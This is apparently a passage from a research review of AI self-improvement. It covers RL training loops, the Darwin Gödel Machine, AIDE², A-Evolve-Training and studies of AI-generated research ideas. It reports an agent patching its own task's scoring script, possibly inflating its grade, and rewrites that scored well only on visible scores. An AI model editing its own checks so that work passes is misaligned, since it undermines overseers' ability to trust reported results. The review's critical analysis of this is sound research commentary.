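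There is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do than that it adds little. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms with the base model, allowing 256 attempts per problem. On the 821 problems, three of the six slightly beat the base model, by at most 0.6 points. All six did so on an easier benchmark. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't show a loss.

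Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, extended what a small model could solve at every number of attempts they tested. But distillation only passes on abilities that the stronger model already has. The stronger model here, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how it got its abilities.

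AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can go far beyond its starting point, since it began with random moves, which would practically never beat a champion. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is harder because there are vastly more possible answers than moves in Go. A language model needs its earlier training to produce anything sensible, and answers far from that training are mostly nonsense that earns no reward. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result.

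The chip company NVIDIA's 2025 work on "prolonged reinforcement learning" showed that training for more steps could expand the range of problems a model can solve, according to the company's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. However, after thousands of steps, the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse.

NVIDIA next had the model make many more attempts at each problem. *BroRL* (2025) argues that training raises the probability of the correct answers it samples, which can lower the probability of correct answers it misses. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing in any one attempt has about an 8% chance of appearing in eight attempts and a 99% chance in 512, so training with more attempts misses fewer of these solutions. In a simulation, correct answers no longer lost probability when the number of attempts was large. Yue and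 colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 attempts to 32, which helped slightly but left the base model ahead.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that models solved some questions after reinforcement learning that they had not solved before, but failed on a larger number that they had previously solved. The gains are evidence against the strict view that training adds nothing, although a model with a limited number of attempts may also solve or miss a question by luck.

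*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a middle position, concluding that short training mostly teaches a model to lay out its answers in a stable format and that longer training also adds a modest improvement in reasoning. It examines 29 grade-school maths problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. But it already solved these problems on 23.5% of random attempts, so they provide little evidence about problems it cannot solve at all.

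The evidence suggests that the models in these experiments mostly became more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, with a smaller and less certain gain in what they could solve at all. The models were small, and the companies with the strongest models don't usually publish the base versions needed for this comparison.

Reliability still matters a lot. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it finishes the task without a mistake about once in a thousand tries. A second model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 35% of tries. Someone who sees only whether each model finishes the task would reasonably say that the second can do something the first cannot.

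Becoming more reliable on easy problems can also help a model solve harder ones. GPT-J started with an accuracy below 1% on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. When Zelikman and colleagues taught it to add without giving it hints, it generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. In a loop like this, each round is limited by what the current model can produce, which may be well beyond what the original could.

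### How the loop goes wrong

A loop can lose variety even when its checker is perfect. Suppose a model uses method A on 90% of its attempts and method B on 10%, and that on the training problems A works half the time and B a quarter of the time. In 1,000 attempts, A produces 450 correct answers and B produces 25. If the model copies these proportions, it will use B on only about 5% of its next attempts. Every round halves the ratio of B to A, so after five rounds B's share is about 0.35%.

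Now suppose a problem can be solved only by B, which again works a quarter of the time. The original model would have had an 80% chance of solving it within 64 attempts. After five rounds, the chance is about 5%. The model has become more accurate on its training problems but has nearly lost the ability to solve this one, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found.

Diversity is hard to measure because differently worded outputs can give the same answer. In some of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, individual tokens became less predictable after training, but the final answers became more alike. Making a model's output more random doesn't fully make up for lost diversity. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's output to match its base model's, the trained model solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model.

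The other danger is training on poorly checked work. A checker that looks only at the final answer can accept bad reasoning. If a model understands half the questions in a five-choice test and guesses the rest, it will get 50% right through understanding and another 10% by luck. One in six of the solutions the checker keeps will then contain worthless reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues saw this effect when they made GPT-J's attempts more random to collect more correct answers. Its arithmetic working gradually became meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

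Without a checker, errors and omissions can build up from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists it among the typical failures of self-improvement, along with loss of diversity and loops that only confirm the model's own judgements.

A rare fact can be lost when a model trains on another model's output. In a simplified example, one of 100 documents mentions the fact. A model trains on these documents and writes 100 new ones, each with a 1% chance of mentioning the fact. A second model trains only on the new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, neither the second model nor any model trained only on its output can learn the fact.

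Keeping the original documents prevents this loss. If the second model trains on the 100 originals as well as the 100 new ones, at least one of the 200 documents mentions the fact, even if none of the new ones do. But the originals don't remove any false statements in the new documents, and they make up a shrinking share of the data if developers add more synthetic text every round.

Text that a model writes for itself can also help in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* describes a model that starts with a fixed stock of human text, generates more text from it and gets better at pretraining tasks, without copying a stronger model. This bears on the question Patel and Han left open, whether models can make useful data once developers have selected the best of the web.

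### What this means for new ideas

Once people have designed a loop, it can raise a model's capability without further research ideas. That supports Clark's view that AI could improve itself without being very inventive. But the designs were new ideas, and they came from people. Zelikman and colleagues came up with giving hints when the loop stalled, and Zhao and colleagues thought of rewarding a model for problems it can only just solve.

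A loop can learn only from attempts that the model makes and the checker identifies as good. Both conditions are much harder to meet in AI research than in arithmetic, because the model may almost never propose an important new method, and testing one is expensive. The loop would be far more likely to reinforce small changes that show a benefit quickly.

STaR and Absolute Zero meet the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, because each model helps make a better one. They may also show some recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, if learning one kind of problem makes the next easier to learn. GPT-J's progress from shorter to longer sums is the best candidate for such a gain. But Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until the improvement levelled off, and the smallest Absolute Zero model also seemed to reach a plateau, so neither shows gains that continue over many generations.

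Neither system meets the stricter definitions. The weights change, but the model doesn't redesign the procedure that changes them, as self-rewriting would require. Absolute Zero automates inventing practice problems, but Socher's definition requires ideas about AI research. There is also no evidence of the compounding speed-up or growing gains that Clark and Lambert describe. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* would call both systems "bounded self-refinement", which means improvement against a fixed outside standard. An open-ended process would also change the standard or the means of improvement. AlphaGo Zero is bounded in the same way. It became far better than any human at Go, but its training didn't make it better at designing Go programs.

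## Agents that rewrite their own code and methods

AlphaGo Zero's training did not change the training program, which people had written. A system that could also edit that program might get better at improving itself. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes such a system mathematically. The machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

### From proof to testing

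The Gödel machine starts with some ordinary problem-solving code and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, its surroundings and its goal. A typical goal is to maximise

*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

which is the expected sum of the rewards *r* from now until the machine's life ends at time *T*. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a pair, the machine makes the switch, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

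If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting, so the machine will not accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

To keep this guarantee, the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful rewrites would be out of reach even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss useful rewrites whose proofs take too long to find. Engineers adopt unproven changes all the time by trying them and measuring what happens, which counts against Schmidhuber's reply that people can't do much without a proof either.

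In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test changes to a coding agent instead of trying to prove that they help. They point out that a new testing tool might help one agent and confuse another, depending on the task and how the underlying model was trained. Nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen. Running the agent with and without the tool on a benchmark gives an answer, although a change can pass a benchmark by luck or help only on that benchmark's tasks.

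Testing does not make a system improve if its edits are poor. *Dalek* (2026) describes an earlier experiment called STOP, in which a program that improves other programs received its own code as input. Average performance rose over successive rounds when GPT-4 wrote the edits and fell when weaker models wrote them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues began with a single coding agent, a language model in a simple scaffold with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the scaffold's code. Changing that code is a programming task, so the researchers expected an agent that programs better to be better at modifying itself.

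The system starts each round by choosing a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children. A simplified version might divide each agent's score by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children would get 10, while one that scores 30% and has none would get 30 and be three times as likely to become the next parent.

The parent agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a feature that might have helped, and adds it to its code to make a new agent. The new agent then attempts ten coding tasks, and 50 more if it passes. On the main benchmark, the best agents attempt 200 in total. A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent on this benchmark scored worse than their own parents.

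After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages. The best Polyglot agent had scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used in the search. Picking the highest scorer on a small set of tasks partly selects for luck. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used in the search.

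The gains carried over to other tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on it. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a small gain over the original agent's 20.0%. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%, so the original scaffold had evidently been limiting the model's performance. They had deliberately kept it simple to leave room for improvement, which makes a comparison with carefully engineered scaffolds more informative. The evolved agent roughly matched the best open-source one on SWE-bench but scored below the best closed-source ones.

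Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. When the original agent made all the edits, scores rose early and soon levelled off. When they removed the archive and always edited the latest working agent, one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system beat both versions. The improved agents seem to have been better editors than the original, which is some evidence of recursive gain in Sunehag's sense. But a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so repeating the comparison often enough to rule out chance would take a long time.

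The weights stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which no agent could edit. People had chosen the benchmarks.

### An agent that does AI research

Coding benchmarks measure only indirectly how well an agent can improve agents. In September 2026, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues graded agents on AI research tasks instead (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). They work for Weco AI, which builds such agents, and their system is called AIDE².

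The agent being improved receives code and a score to raise, such as a program that trains a model and the trained model's accuracy. It drafts solutions, fixes their bugs and refines the promising ones until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. A second agent then rewrites the first agent's code, including the code for choosing which solution to work on and what to remember, but the underlying models stay fixed.

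To grade a rewritten agent *a*, AIDE² runs it on *T* tasks and averages the results:

*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ *s*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is the score of the agent's final solution to task *t* on data the agent never sees. The tasks cover machine learning, programming-contest puzzles and the design of scaffolds. AIDE² accepts a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the scores that agents could see. The fixed budget also stops an agent from winning by spending more.

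In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The accepted rewrites were proposals 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not become more frequent as the run went on. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. The seven rewrites gained only about 0.011 each on average, so some of them may have been luck.

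They then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After proposal 47 | After proposal 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, machine-learning research | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
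| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Weco's staff had developed the agent in the last column over two years, so beating it is a stronger result than beating the starting agent, which was deliberately pared down. But after proposal 47, only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose, so the later rewrites may mostly have fitted the agent to the tasks used for selection, or helped with only one kind of problem.

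The weather result is the most surprising because the selection tasks included nothing like it. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting program in all three attempts, while the starting agent and Weco's own agent each found something comparable at most once. As with the trained models in the previous section, the improvement seems to be largely that the stronger system reliably finds what a weaker one finds occasionally.

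A better scaffold can also make up for a weaker model. With a larger budget, the final agent running on Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, while the starting agent running on the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796. On MLE-Bench, though, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

*Dalek* cites less encouraging work by Wang and colleagues (2026). With feedback and computation held equal, they found that automatic changes to scaffolds did not consistently beat letting the agent compute for longer, and helped little on new tasks. Srikanth and colleagues gave the finished agents equal budgets in each comparison but did not count the eight-day search that produced the evolved ones. Whether such a search is worthwhile depends on how much work the agent does afterwards.

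### Whether better agents make better improvers

In the main AIDE² run, Weco's human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites, and the improved agents never edited themselves. The arrangement resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made every edit. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the key question in recursive self-improvement is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one, which the rewrites in this run did not do.

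Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from proposal 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with Weco's agent in the same role, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps and Weco's after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

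The test also compared the evolved agent with Weco's strong human-built agent, not with the agent it had evolved from. Nobody has reported a comparison with the starting agent. If that agent would have done much worse in the same job, then a draw with Weco's agent would already be a recursive gain.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a preprint without peer review, compares an improver with its own updated version. The original added 4.9 points to a system's average score in one round, and the updated one added 7.2. By the fifth round, the original was adding only 0.7 points and the updated version 1.4. Updating the improver raised the level at which progress would stop, but both versions' gains still fell by roughly half each round. If the updated version's gains kept halving, all later rounds together would add only about 1.4 points.

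### Changing how a model trains

Rewriting a scaffold does not change the model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that works on post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The researchers entered it in a public NVIDIA competition to make a 30-billion-weight model better at logic puzzles.

Each round used eight identical coding agents. One repeated the unchanged recipe to show how much results vary by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change to the data or training. Another agent read their results and wrote the research plan for the next round. Every round started from the same human-written code, so an accidental effect of one recipe could not carry over into later ones. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that handed work to each other, but small unnoticed variations built up and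 spoiled the comparisons.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On 1 June 2026 the result ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. The system had checked the leaderboard after every round, so the final score is not a fully independent test. Shi and colleagues have also run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

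Shi and colleagues consider the third round more important than the final score. The agents raised the internal test score to a record, mainly by training on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The plan for round 4 was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle. The researchers call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

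The agents worked out that this internal score had become misleading and what to do about it, but they did so by applying rules that people had written. Two of the planning agent's permanent rules were that the leaderboard has final authority and that a gap between it and the internal test is a warning sign. The reversal happened once, in an experiment that has not been repeated.

A-Evolve-Training shows that agents can run a long, expensive training project without supervision once people have built a working setup. As in Karpathy's project, however, the improved model does not replace the agents that train it.

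### What was in the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine edited its own code so that it could view part of a file, replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best. These edits were useful, but developers had already built such features into coding agents by hand. The changes in A-Evolve-Training, such as a different training schedule or mixture of data, are also standard practice.

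The final AIDE² agent is more elaborate. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final one sorts its solutions by five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and mostly uses a rule called UCB1 to decide which strategy to pursue. In its standard form, UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of tries so far and *n* is how many of them went to that option. Suppose that, after 20 tries, one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 16 tries and another 0.60 over four. Their values are about 1.31 and 1.82, so the rule picks the neglected one. Computer scientists published it in 2002.

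The agent also replaces its full history with a short summary, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run. When bugs are frequent, it adds reminders of recent errors. Another new rule was meant to keep the agent from choosing solutions that scored high by luck, but it never changed the agent's choice on the four outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues concede they don't know which parts of the agent help and which are useless leftovers.

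They also compared ten representative rejected proposals with the literature. Nine resembled known methods, including restart rules, majority voting and genetic algorithms that exchange members between separate populations. The tenth treated frequent returns to the same solution as a sign of overfitting. They found no direct precedent for it, and it scored 0.004 below the best agent, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Because they chose the examples, nine in ten is not an estimate of how often the proposals resembled known methods. Failing to find a precedent is only weak evidence that an idea is new.

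None of these systems has demonstrably produced an idea that is both new to the field and valuable. The models adapted known techniques to the code they were working on, sometimes combining them in ways that may be new in detail, and testing showed which ones helped. This process outdid two years of human work on Weco's agent, which supports Clark's view that AI can make progress without radical ideas.

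The final AIDE² agent contained one edit that went outside the usual limits, a patch that stopped one task's scoring script from crashing whenever a single test case failed. The repair was legitimate, and the evolved agents exploited flawed scores less than the starting agent did. In a separate test of 38 cases, the share in which an agent's code looked fast in isolation but lost most of its advantage or crashed in real use fell from 55% to 32%. Still, an agent that can repair its own test might also be able to weaken it. The patch may also have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research, since solutions that used to crash the script could now earn points.

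### Who decides what counts as better

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, sorts them by what the system improves and how much people are involved. The system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. People may review each change, audit the outcomes of an automatic process, or take no part. In nearly all the papers, scoring is automatic and people audit the outcomes.

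By this scheme, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² improve behaviour in use, while A-Evolve-Training improves weights by automating research. In all three, people supplied the evaluator. The survey calls the evaluator the recurring bottleneck, since every such loop assumes that some signal can substitute for human judgement. Very few systems rewrite their own standard of success without anyone checking. The survey's greatest safety concerns are about these systems, because nothing outside them would determine what "better" means.

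The survey also identifies setting research direction, including deciding what is worth evaluating, as the bottleneck that keeps people involved. The three systems fit this description but don't test it. Their designers fixed the goals in advance, so the experiments can't show whether an AI would have chosen good ones.

The survey is a better guide to what researchers are studying than to which methods work. About three-quarters of its papers date from 2026, one person sorted them, and AI companies publish only some of their work.

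Another 2026 scheme ranks systems by how much of the improvement process they handle. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) attributes it to Duan and colleagues and describes five levels, from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead development at the lower levels, and systems at higher levels increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them. The scheme comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

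Designing a system to reach the top level is easier than showing that reaching it helps. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperagents, a system in which even the agent that proposes changes can be edited. Such edits might make that agent worse, so *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) ranks evidence of improvement rather than degree of autonomy. Its lowest grade is for adapting within one task, the second is for gains that last, and the third is for changes to the improvement process that later rounds inherit. The highest is for a controlled test in which the revised improver does better than the old one. The ignition test was meant to reach the highest grade but did not.

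Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He says computer systems have refined themselves through evolution and reinforcement learning for decades without doing the research needed to build a stronger successor. He argues that real recursive self-improvement would require a system to improve its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world.

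His objection is strong against claims of full autonomy, because all three systems depended on models, computers and tests that people supplied. It is weaker against the idea that AI can speed up its own development with people involved, since A-Evolve-Training did improve a model's training and Google has used AlphaEvolve in designing chips. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that in the paper behind the five-level scheme, AI takes over the work little by little. If so, people may never be able to point to one model as the final one they built themselves. The real-world testing that Bentley demands would still limit the pace, because some faults appear only after months of use, whereas a benchmark can grade an agent in hours or days.

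## Testing the research ideas that AI systems propose

The success of AIDE² and the other self-modifying agents is weak evidence that AI can propose good research ideas, since most of their edits resembled known methods. Chenglei Si, a researcher at Stanford University, and several colleagues have tested this ability more directly since 2024. They first asked experts to judge written descriptions of AI ideas, then paid researchers to carry the ideas out, and finally automated the experiments.

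### Judging ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals from 49 expert researchers with proposals from an AI agent. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, that is, of wording or structuring the instructions a model receives. Such projects need little computing power, so other researchers could carry them out later. Each expert chose one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving mathematical accuracy, and had ten days to write a proposal. The agent wrote a proposal on the same topic, so neither side could gain by picking more exciting topics.

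The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each topic, it collected up to 120 related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and discarded near-duplicates. It then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, giving the better one a point each time, and submitted the top scorers. For a third group of proposals, Si chose the best of the agent's ideas by hand.

Another model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that the wording would not reveal whether a person or an AI wrote it. In a small check, experts trying to distinguish the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

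| Average score | Experts' ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility were not significant. The 49 ideas that Si chose had the highest overall score, and the agent had chosen only 17 of them itself. The agent may therefore have generated better ideas than the ones it chose.

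The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI had beaten typical ideas that researchers came up with in a hurry, which is easier than beating ideas they would spend a year on.

Only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, and new ones became rarer as it generated more, even though it had a list of its earlier titles and instructions to avoid them. A system that relies on trying many ideas gains little from more attempts if most are repeats.

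### Carrying the ideas out

A proposal that looks good can still fail when researchers test it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the first study, assigned at random within a preferred topic. The AI had produced 24 of these ideas and experts had produced 19. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing which ideas came from AI.

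| Average score | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell further than the experts' ideas on all four measures, and the difference is probably not due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their lead, because 43 projects are too few to establish that they ended up worse than the experts' ideas when each idea counts once.

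Reviewers of a proposal often assume that the method will work, but once there are results they can see whether it did. One AI-generated idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The finished papers also revealed weaknesses that reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned, such as high computing needs and comparisons with only the simplest alternatives.

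Poor execution probably doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers gave both groups similar scores for the quality of the code and for faithfulness to the original idea, although researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113). Six AI proposals had called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

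The experts who judged the proposals were not good at predicting which would work either. In most cases, scores before execution were only weakly related to scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting even tended to get lower excitement scores as papers. A fair test of an AI's research taste should therefore compare it with that of experts.

### What a novelty score measures

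The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by about a point after the ideas were carried out, even though nobody had changed their central methods. The scores should have changed little if they measured only whether a method was new to the field. A proposal's novelty score seems to depend partly on how unfamiliar the proposal looks to one reader, who spent about half an hour on it in the 2024 study.

A reviewer may not know the closest earlier work. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new, and reviewers may have missed other cases. Si and colleagues also checked how often reviewers agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. The reviewers agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Reviewers at two large AI conferences, who see finished papers, agreed 66% and 72% of the time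 on the same measure. An average over many reviews can still reveal a difference between groups, but one reviewer's opinion of one idea is weak evidence.

Reuse of existing work is particularly hard to detect. A language model can describe a known method in new words and under a new name, and a reviewer who doesn't know the original may call it novel. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) warn that models may reproduce existing research with slight changes of language. Detecting this requires searching for the same mechanism under other names. AI reviewers may not help much. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

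Scoring ideas one at a time cannot show whether a model has produced twenty versions of the same idea. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* therefore compares the full range of AI-generated ideas with the range found in human papers.

Novelty is also a poor guide to whether an idea will work. In the 2024 reviews, made before reviewers saw results, novelty scores had a correlation of 0.73 with overall scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Their correlation with expected effectiveness was 0.36, and with feasibility it was close to zero. Reviewers tended to like ideas that seemed new, whether or not they seemed practical.

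### Letting experiments choose

Paying someone to work for a hundred hours on each idea limits how many ideas a study can test. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model turns each idea into changes to a program, and other software finds free processors, runs the program and returns its score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 wrote the code, over 90% of those models' ideas about pretraining resulted in code that ran. Yang's dissertation, *Continually self-improving AI*, presents the work as a step towards AI designed by AI.

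The researchers set two problems. One was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The other was to improve the reinforcement learning that teaches a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve maths problems.

In the evolutionary search, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas in each of ten rounds. After the first round, about half the proposals combined the strengths of ideas that had beaten the starting program, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas. The share that had to differ then gradually fell.

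| Problem | Starting program | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Maths accuracy after post-training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The human record of 2.1 minutes comes from a public contest to speed up the same training task, and the human score of 68.8% comes from the best student in a Stanford course. Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.4%, a small lead of 0.6 points. It achieved this by removing two standard corrections from the learning method and carefully tuning the settings, which were useful changes but not a major new idea.

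In GPT-5's pretraining search, ideas that changed the algorithm had a higher average error (3.894) than ideas that only changed settings (3.254). But the best algorithmic idea had a lower error (3.170) than the best change of settings (3.195).

This difference matters in reinforcement learning, which rewards ideas that do well on average. Si and colleagues used the automated experiments to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose better ideas. An idea earned a reward equal to its score, or zero if its program failed to run. On the maths problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve.

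A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50%. An ambitious idea scores zero half the time because its code fails, 40% on 49 tries in a hundred, and 70% on the remaining try. Its average is therefore

0.50 × 0 + 0.49 × 40 + 0.01 × 70 = 20.3%

If a model proposes 128 safe ideas and 128 ambitious ones, and each ambitious idea has a 1% chance of a 70% result, the average result is about 35% and the chance of at least one 70% result is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. Training makes the safe ideas more common because they score higher on average. Once the model proposes 243 safe ideas and 13 ambitious ones, the average rises to about 48%, but the chance of at least one 70% result falls to about 12%.

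The real model's ideas narrowed in much the same way. At the start of pretraining research, 51 of its 128 ideas used one of two simple tricks, and by the end 119 did. One trick replaced a standard part of the network with a similar one, and the other averaged the network's weights from several points in training. The model's written reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that came from longer reasoning were more complicated and their code failed more often. Yue and colleagues had found a similar narrowing in models trained on maths problems.

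Evolutionary search avoids some of this because it keeps the best ideas, deliberately looks for different ones and leaves the model unchanged. But the search used much stronger models than Qwen3-30B, which makes the two methods hard to compare fairly. Even with search, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 stopped improving early, and only Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas in later rounds.

The reinforcement-learning experiment came closer to recursion than the search did, because it used the results of a model's ideas to train that same model. The model came to produce modest ideas more reliably, but got no better at producing exceptional ones. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer output and penalising similar ideas, but stopped early when they saw no clear gains.

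Some of the ideas closely resembled methods that researchers had published within the previous three months. Sonnet 4.5 proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same question, and Opus 4.5 proposed mixing information from the previous few tokens into each token before the attention step. The models had no search tool. If the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, the models found these ideas independently, which would be a sign of real ability even though the ideas were not new to the field. Si and colleagues did not assess novelty or test whether the best ideas help larger models.

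### Research without a ready-made score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers no program could score. The questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models can take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have shifted from the expected data.

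The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for using AI models and a separate budget for processors. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the table paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the experiments.

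The agents' first ideas were reasonable too. Both reviewers thought they resembled the original authors' early approaches. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap", because a few failed methods do not rule out all the others.

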